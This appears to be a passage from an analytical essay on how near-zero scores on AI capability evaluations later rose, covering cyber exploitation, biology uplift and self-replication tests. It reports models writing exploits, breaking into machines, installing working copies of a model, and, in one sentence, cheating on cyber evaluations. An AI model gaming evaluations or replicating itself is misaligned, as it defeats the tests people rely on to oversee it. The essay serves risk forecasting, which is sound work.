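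By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and number of attempts, so 25% isn't a new benchmark score. Still, a near-zero score for five named models at $300 per problem didn't mean that the problems would stay unsolved for long.

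Scores on other benchmarks have risen without a sudden jump. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%, according to Understanding AI. By September 2026, leading models with tools scored between 57% and 65%. The best score was already somewhat above zero when the exam came out, and later scores would not have greatly surprised anyone who had followed the earlier ones.

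### Systematic studies

The largest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Across the 1,079 histories it classified, record scores grew steadily in about 43%, rose early and then levelled off in 35%, and stayed nearly flat before rising sharply in 22%.

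That 22% isn't the missing base rate. Ott and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, regardless of level, so a benchmark could be "flat" at 70%. They also included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year, which excluded any test that stayed at zero. About half of all the benchmarks they collected had results from fewer than three points in time, too few to tell whether those tests were too hard, too easy or just unpopular.

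Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. Their index measures whether the gap between the best and fifth-best model is small compared with the margin of error, not whether models have mastered the test. A benchmark on which all five models scored zero would therefore get the highest possible saturation rating. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this, and call a cluster of low scores stagnation. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore not the share of benchmarks that models have passed.

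The sample also favours tests that developers like to report. Benchmarks taken from developers' own publications were included only if they appeared in at least five of them, and companies presumably have little interest in repeatedly publishing zeros. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be chance.

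### How far the analogy goes

Benchmark builders often choose tasks just beyond what current models can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, recalls that it was once "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". Builders now have to look harder for tasks that models fail. Tom Adamczewski, also of Epoch, designed the programming benchmark MirrorCode to be very difficult, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before it was released.

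A test built this way starts near zero because of how the builders chose its questions. In an extreme case, suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of a large set of questions, and the builders keep only those it gets wrong on one try. They would publish a score of 0% for that model, but it would score about 30% if they ran it again. Dangerous-capability tests start from a threat, which can be far beyond current models or quite close to them. Scores therefore probably rise faster on benchmarks whose questions were chosen to be just beyond current models than on a typical danger test, at least when the threat is far beyond those models.

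A second bias is that successes are more likely to become famous. People retell the story of the Grand Challenge because the second race went so well, and few would retell it if both races had failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the same bias in reports of AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without a count of the failures, readers can't calculate a success rate from the announced solutions.

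Competitors also prepare for a known target. The Grand Challenge offered $2 million for one specific feat. ARC Prize suspects that developers have trained models on many ARC-like puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Developers have much less reason to practise for a test of dangerous abilities, and some try to keep those abilities out of their models.

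That difference has limits, because general improvements can raise scores on tests that nobody is aiming at. There is some evidence of this even where a developer had some of the questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. With so few problems the gap may be noise, but the result doesn't look like memorisation. Scores on dangerous-capability tests that overlap with ordinary programming may therefore rise as fast as those on general benchmarks, while scores on tests that need knowledge that developers leave out of training could lag well behind.

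### An unbiased count

For a fair count, researchers would have to choose the benchmarks before anyone knew the outcomes. They could take every benchmark published in a given period on which the best model scored 5% or less, including obscure ones, and fix the passing score in advance. They would then run each new model on all of them, with the same questions and scoring. FrontierMath Erdős already works roughly like this, since it has a fixed set of problems and a stated budget, and Epoch reports the failures. But it is only one benchmark, and its problems are among the hardest of their kind.

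When people stop running some benchmarks, it becomes uncertain what share of them models can pass. Suppose that ten benchmarks start near zero. After a year, models have passed four and not yet passed three, and people have stopped running the other three. Leaving out the abandoned tests gives a pass rate of four in seven, or 57%. The true rate is 40% if models would have failed all three abandoned tests, and 70% if they would have passed them all. The published record has many such gaps, and the only sure way to close them is to keep running the tests.

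The count would also have to allow for shared causes. Burnham describes three waves in which scores on many hard tests rose at about the same time: the arrival of models around GPT-4, then reasoning models, then coding agents that worked. The same o3 preview raised scores on both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. If scores on a hundred benchmarks rose in three waves, they would be closer to three independent observations than to a hundred, so the base rate would have a wide margin of error even if researchers collected every score.

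Researchers should record how long scores stay near zero, counting in model generations as well as months, and do so separately for each developer. On Tier 4 in early 2026, one company's best model scored under 10% while another's was approaching 40%. A developer that relied on its own low score would have underestimated what models in general could do and, within months, what its own models could do.

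## What followed near-zero scores on cyber evaluations

Cyber evaluations provide the fullest record of what has followed near-zero scores on tests of dangerous abilities. In the best-documented case, the low score lasted about two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in March it described the model as far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 "generally had a near-0% success rate" at developing exploits by itself, and introduced a new Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, that was much better at this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could secure their software before similar models became widely available.

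### Exploits for Firefox 147

The clearest comparison is of how well the models could exploit flaws in the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages, and the developers fixed them in version 148. It could clearly find flaws, since all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported from its tests were real. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

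The 181 came from 250 attempts, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had turned the task into a formal test with five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone doesn't allow. It earned half a point for partial control and a full point for a working exploit. The percentages appear only in the card's charts, which the web page *Firefox 147* transcribes. The table adds later models from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

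| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit | Full exploits as a share of attempts with any control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |

Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in two of 250 attempts (0.8%) and at least partly succeeded in 38 (15.2%). A pass-or-fail score would have counted the 36 partial successes as failures. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, two successes in 250 attempts put an upper limit of about 2.5% on the model's rate of full success. That limit was probably correct for Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview's success rate was 29 times the limit.

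Most of the improvement came in the later part of the task. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of attempts that gained any control rose five- to sixfold, while the share of those that went on to a full exploit rose about sixteenfold. The Opus models took longer to make the same change. Opus 4.8 gained some control in more than two thirds of its attempts but completed a full exploit in only 8.8%, and Opus 5 then completed one in more than half. Opus 4.8's two scores together gave good reason not to rely on the 8.8%.

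The figure of 181 also depends heavily on two flaws. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts exploited the same two, whichever crash it started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. The rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, but the share of attempts that gained at least partial control stayed about the same, at 85.2%. Opus 4.6 gained partial control in 7.6% of attempts and produced no full exploits. An evaluator who had run only this harder version and counted only full exploits would have seen two near-zero scores in a row and missed most of the difference between the models.

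Removing the two flaws instead raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of at least partial control from 4.4% to 12.0%. Based on a few logs, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. If so, its original score was low partly because it chose its targets badly. It also did better than Opus 4.6 on the harder version, so partial scores near zero may not rank models reliably.

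The test environment left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines a compromised part of the browser, and other layers of protection, so a full exploit in this test would not by itself have taken over a user's computer. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that got past such protections, but the 72.4% doesn't measure how often it could do that.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

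### The crash-severity scale

Anthropic also had a partial-credit scale that covered far more software. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. An ordinary crash is level 1, and complete control over what the program does next is level 5. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where testers can feed data into the software.

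Opus 4.6 reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. It never reached level 4 or 5. Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same results. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a few at levels 3 and 4. It reached level 5 on ten different targets, all fully patched.

Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a rate of 0.14%, which would still count as near zero, but those successes matter to the people who maintain or use the ten programs. The zero for Opus 4.6 was unusually strong evidence about that model. By the rule of three, 7,000 failures put an upper limit of about 0.04% on its success rate, or three successes in another 7,000 attempts. Mythos Preview still exceeded that limit with its ten successes.

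This was hard to predict from the lower levels. Opus 4.6's count fell by a factor of about 100 between levels 2 and 3. Extending that pattern would have predicted no crashes at level 5, even for a model that caused twice as many crashes overall. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many at the lowest two levels, but it was also far better at turning crashes into control.

For later tests, Anthropic switched to a smaller set of about 830 entry points, all with inputs known to cause a crash, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Opus 4.8 caused a crash on 38.5% of targets and got no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Opus 5 caused a crash on 79.4% and reached level 5 on four targets. Mythos 5 caused a crash on 80.0% and reached level 5 on 13 targets, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports 78.7% and 17 targets. The share of targets with any crash no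 longer distinguished between the last three models, even though their ability to exploit the crashes differed considerably.

### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a network of about 20 computers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, making it the first model to complete the range. A later Mythos Preview checkpoint finished six of ten, AISI reported in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

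An average of 16 steps sounds like half the ability needed, but if all steps were equally hard it would mean that Opus 4.6 was much closer. In this equal-step model, where each step succeeds with chance q and the first failure ends the run, the average number of steps passed is

q(1 − q^32) / (1 − q)

This equals 16 when q is about 0.953. The chance of completing the range is q^32, or about 22%, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two runs in ten. It finished none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps gives a q of about 0.976 and a completion rate of 46%, but the observed rate was 30%. If the equal-step model were right for both, they would together finish three or fewer of their twenty runs only about 5% of the time.

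The failed runs are another reason to doubt that the steps are equally hard. Mythos Preview passed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three completed runs, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. Opus 4.6's failed runs averaged about 16. If all steps were equally hard, those averages would be about 13 for Mythos Preview and 12 for Opus 4.6. The higher actual averages suggest that both models often got stuck on a few hard steps in the middle or later part of the range.

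An average of 16 steps doesn't determine the completion rate. If every run stopped after 16 steps, the completion rate would be zero. If half the runs finished and the rest failed immediately, the average would still be 16, but the completion rate would be 50%.

A less extreme example fits the results fairly well. Suppose that step 18 succeeds only 10% of the time and each of the other 31 steps succeeds 98.5% of the time. A run then completes about 16 steps on average, and 6% of runs complete every step, so ten runs would all fail about half the time. If the next model improves only on step 18, from 10% to 50%, the average rises by just four steps, to 20, but the completion rate rises to 31%.

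The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also seems to have met an obstacle. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such records don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long attack. The distinction matters for predicting the next model because a missing skill could hold back several generations, while better planning might get a model past many obstacles at once.

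### Which results could have given warning

The results from The Last Ones were the best warning among Anthropic's and AISI's partial-credit results. A model that on average gets halfway through a long attack is not far from completing one, unless a later step is almost impossible. The partial successes on Firefox were a weaker sign, and the crash counts would probably have reassured people too much.

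These results were also less useful because some were published late. By late March, AISI had published range results for seven models, including Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not publish the crash counts and the 15.2% for Firefox until April, when it announced Mythos Preview. Before then, people outside the company knew that Opus 4.6 had produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, but not how often it had come close.

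Researchers have since developed better scales. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which breaks exploiting a flaw into 16 abilities that a program can check. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress at the intermediate levels. Opus 4.6 achieved no full exploits, while Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws. Progress at the intermediate levels would have been a useful early sign, but the benchmark appeared only after Mythos Preview.

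Later scores on ExploitBench show that full exploits can follow quickly. The averages below come from runs in which the scaffold prompted models to continue if they stopped early, while the counts of full exploits cover all 410 runs.

| Model | Average abilities shown, out of 16 | Full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |
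| Mythos 5.1 | 12.6 | 222 |

Models that show about a third of the abilities almost never produce a full exploit, while those that show about two thirds often do. The results from the five models don't show where between those levels full exploits start to increase, so an evaluator who saw an average of seven or eight abilities could only guess how soon full exploits would become common.

A high partial score can also overstate how close a model is to producing a full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could attack flaws that software companies had fixed but many users had not patched. On 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each caused the right crash for 13, Opus 4.8 for 15 and Mythos Preview for 18. Mythos Preview used eight of these flaws to take full control of the system, while the other models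 did so with none. The rise from 15 crashes to 18 would have been a poor basis for predicting eight full exploits. Xiao and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, which is a more useful warning than its crash count because it concerns the stage at which the model was failing.

Outside analysts also found most of the improvement at that stage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them is less clear. Companies using it reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on the search. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so their near-zero scores for complete attacks reflected the step they were worst at.

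### Cooling Tower and the later checkpoint

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. When AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April, no model had completed the range. AISI warned against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office-network part. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

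Anthropic had treated the initial failure as somewhat reassuring. In its April system card, it called Mythos Preview a significant step up but said that the model's failure to complete the industrial range "bounded" the improvement. According to Epoch AI, the early tests used an internal checkpoint that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The published zero was therefore already out of date for the people using the model. Some early claims that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 also relied on tests of the weaker checkpoint.

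The later checkpoint may not have been much better at this task, despite the change from zero to three. If both checkpoints had a 15% chance of success on each attempt and AISI gave each ten attempts, the earlier one would fail every time about 20% of the time, and the later one would succeed at least three times about 18% of the time. The later checkpoint also completed The Last Ones more often, which makes a real improvement more likely. Whether or not the model improved, the zero was a poor guide to what it could do a month later, before Anthropic had released a successor.

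By July, the next models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, had both failed to complete Cooling Tower, even though they did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tests overall. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, but fewer than Mythos Preview. Newer models don't improve on every task, and a developer who saw only the results for Mythos 5 could have missed that an older model had already completed Cooling Tower.

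### Zeros on other cyber tests

Low scores on cyber tests had already risen before Mythos Preview. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on its hardest group of tasks until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Steady improvement on easy and medium tasks over the previous 18 months had given some warning. The models and scaffolds changed together, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from each. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, no model had succeeded before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later.

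Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, according to Epoch AI's compilation. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular told Epoch that the companies' results are comparable. Because the zeros and the higher scores come from different developers, they don't show how fast any one company's models improved.

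Anthropic's July report covers only nine of the challenges, and the scores on them are higher. On average, Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%, Opus 5 33.7%, Mythos 5 47.0% and the smaller Sonnet 5 3.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% in the earlier results, so comparing that score with Opus 5's 33.7% would overstate the improvement.

### Missing defences and the harder ranges

Most of these tests are easier than an attack on a well-defended organisation. AISI's early ranges have no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use. They record detections, but nobody acts on them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network and a stated goal. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. CyScenarioBench is more realistic in this respect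 because it includes responsive monitoring and simulated employees.

AISI has since built ranges with better security. One of them, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every computer, disables outdated protocols and protects network traffic from tampering. In July, AISI reported that no model it had tested had completed the range. In its best attempt, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any model before it, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. For someone worried about a first success, the best attempt is probably more important than the average, but it is based on very few runs.

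A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but both newer OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

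About eight weeks separated OpenAI's reports on Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Scores rose more sharply between them than they had with Mythos Preview on AISI's earlier ranges, where even the later Mythos Preview checkpoint failed some runs. AISI published the scores together in December, so the public never saw Sol's zero on its own, when it might have been reassuring. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure underlying ability, not what an ordinary user could get the released models to do.

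High scores need checking too, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who check the logs of failed runs for broken tools or refusals also have reason to check the logs of successful runs for cheating, especially when a score rises suddenly.

Some limits remained in the second half of 2026. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%, even though its success at breaking into systems had risen sharply.

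## What followed low scores on biology and autonomy evaluations

Most cyber tests end in something a program can check, such as a flag or a working exploit. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators rely largely on trials that compare people with and without access to a model. The reassuring result in these trials is "no measurable uplift", meaning that the model gave people no advantage beyond what chance could explain. Autonomy tests, like cyber tests, produce scores of zero, and on some of them later models soon scored above zero.

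### What a null result can miss

Many people may succeed in a trial that finds no uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = success rate with the model / success rate without it

U is 1 if the model makes no difference, whether both groups succeed 5% of the time or 95%. If nobody in either group succeeds, U is undefined, and the trial shows only that the task was hard. If only people with the model succeed, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning in itself, because the model has enabled someone to do what they couldn't do before.

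A run of failures by a model puts an upper limit on one success rate. An uplift trial has to estimate and compare two, using people who differ in skill and effort, so even a large effect can be hard to detect. Suppose ten novices try a task with a model and ten try it without, and the model raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. On average, four people would succeed with the model and one without it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, that difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Significance requires at least four successes against none, six against one, seven against two, and so on. The trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of that size, is 29%. About seven times in ten, the researchers would report no significant difference even though the model had quadrupled the chance of success.

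Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and say that most existing studies have less. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to run an equivalence test as well, which means deciding beforehand how much uplift would be tolerable and then checking whether the data rule out anything larger.

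### Early trials of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested language models available in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups and wrote attack plans. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Experts rated the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

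The study was small but still informative. Its test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so using a model probably didn't improve the average plan by as much as one point. None of the twelve plans was a good enough basis for an effective attack. These results are reasonable evidence that those models, used in that way, did not turn weak plans into workable ones.

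The result is much weaker evidence about what the models could have contributed with fewer restrictions. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users turned to the internet instead. Differences between teams also mattered more than access to a model. An extra team with experience in getting around safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, but mainly because its members had read the academic literature carefully. Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

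*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a similar result from OpenAI. In a trial of 100 people, those with GPT-4 and the internet gave only slightly more accurate answers about creating biological threats than those with the internet alone, and the difference wasn't significant.

### Written tests and work on screen

Models were never near zero on the main written tests. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, models in 2022 scored about 40% below experts with doctorates. They overtook the experts in early 2024 and were up to 60% ahead by 2025. On troubleshooting questions, the first model passed the experts in mid-2024, and the best later scored almost 90% above the experts' 44%. On questions that included photographs, models did not pass the experts until mid-2025.

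Companies had used models' below-expert scores to help rule out biological risk, according to a METR (2026) article by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so that argument no longer held. Models still scored well below the maximum on the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, Opus 4.6 48.3% and human experts 22.1%, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card.

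Models with better written scores did help novices do better work, at least on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without much biology experience questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The UK institute's study of novices writing laboratory instructions had a similarly clear result, a 4.7-fold increase in odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

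Zhang and colleagues' study had few participants for such broad conclusions. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without a model, and they all knew which condition they were in. But expectation alone is unlikely to explain an effect of this size. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were probably getting less out of the models than they could have.

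### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices would also do better at a lab bench. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them frontier models without the usual safety classifiers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Four people with a model (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded on all three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

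The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 400 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

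The result is more useful for ruling out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting, and the interval excludes an increase that large for these novices, models and tasks. The result also surprised the forecasters, who had overestimated both the models and the novices.

Partial results favored the group with models. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without a model (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but that count overstates the evidence because the same people appear at every step, and someone who starts a task early can add to the total many times. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a model makes success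 on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

Models helped a lot with on-screen tasks but little with lab work, probably in part because lab work requires physical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some techniques better than text does. A difference in model generation is unlikely to explain the gap, since both studies used models from about the same time.

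But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, the task that people had expected to depend on hands-on teaching. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could correct these mistakes because they occur in on-screen work, and completion rates might then rise even if nobody's laboratory technique improved.

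Users could also improve without a new model. Two fifths of the participants with a model never uploaded a photograph to it, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. In this trial, participants who used the model more did no better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. However, it gives no figures, and the participants who used the model most may have been the most capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A null result for novices may therefore not apply to them.

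Anthropic's later virology trial, which tested written planning, shows how a pass-or-fail count could hide progress here too. According to *Section 2*, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Counting only complete protocols would have given Mythos Preview a zero and missed the drop of about a third in errors from Opus 4.6. But errors had risen from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so error counts would have been a poor basis for predicting the next result.

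By June 2026, Anthropic was treating its newer Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk from public evidence and concluded that there wasn't enough.

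### Early tests of autonomous replication

Early autonomy evaluations produced more obvious failures. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude to see whether they could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to running a targeted phishing attack, and the agents completed only the easiest. In one phishing attempt, an agent researched the wrong person because they shared the target's name.

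Human overseers overrode the agents' refusals, so refusals didn't cause these failures. Kinniment and colleagues had also chosen tasks they considered easier than real replication, so the failures left some margin of safety. They concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. But they warned that unless evaluators also tested the next generation during training, these tests gave no good assurance about models trained with, for instance, 100 times the effective computing power.

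Google's first Gemini models did little better. *Gemini* (2023) reports that agents built on them were not close to succeeding on most tasks involving acquiring resources and improving themselves. This line of work included "Implement paper", the four-milestone task that both models failed at every stage in a 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers put the chance of completing it below one in 2,700. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun with later models, so outsiders can't tell how long that near-zero result lasted.

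Tests of the separate components of self-replication have a longer record. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication benchmark. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute cautions that RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of real actions. Models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running, so a high average across components didn't mean that a model could complete the whole sequence. Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour also rose, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

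### Replication from start to finish

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a single test in which an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The table gives the results for three releases from each of two developers, excluding runs in which the model refused.

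| Model | Release | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

After GPT-5 failed, it would have been right to predict that the next tested model would also fail, but the same prediction after GPT-5.1 would have been badly wrong. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 3.5% on its success rate. Four months later, GPT-5.4's success rate was almost ten times that limit.

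Results on the intermediate steps gave some warning. All six models broke into the target at high rates, including the two that never produced a working copy, so the remaining obstacle was mostly installation. The pattern was similar for smaller open-weight models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the target in 36% of 25 runs but never completed a copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, took control in 81% of 31 runs and produced a working copy in 13%.

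The way refusals are counted affects how large the rise looks. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Its success rate was 33% with those runs excluded, and would be 15% if they counted as failures. Air and colleagues were measuring ability, so excluding refusals makes sense, but the remaining runs may not be typical of all the prompts they tried.

The 81% success rate doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 could spread across the internet. The target had one easy weakness and no defences, and the agent was told to replicate. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. They also didn't have to earn money or buy computing power, which the 2023 definition of autonomous replication required. The test measures a narrower ability, but scores on it rose from two zeros to a substantial success rate within one year.

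### AI research tasks

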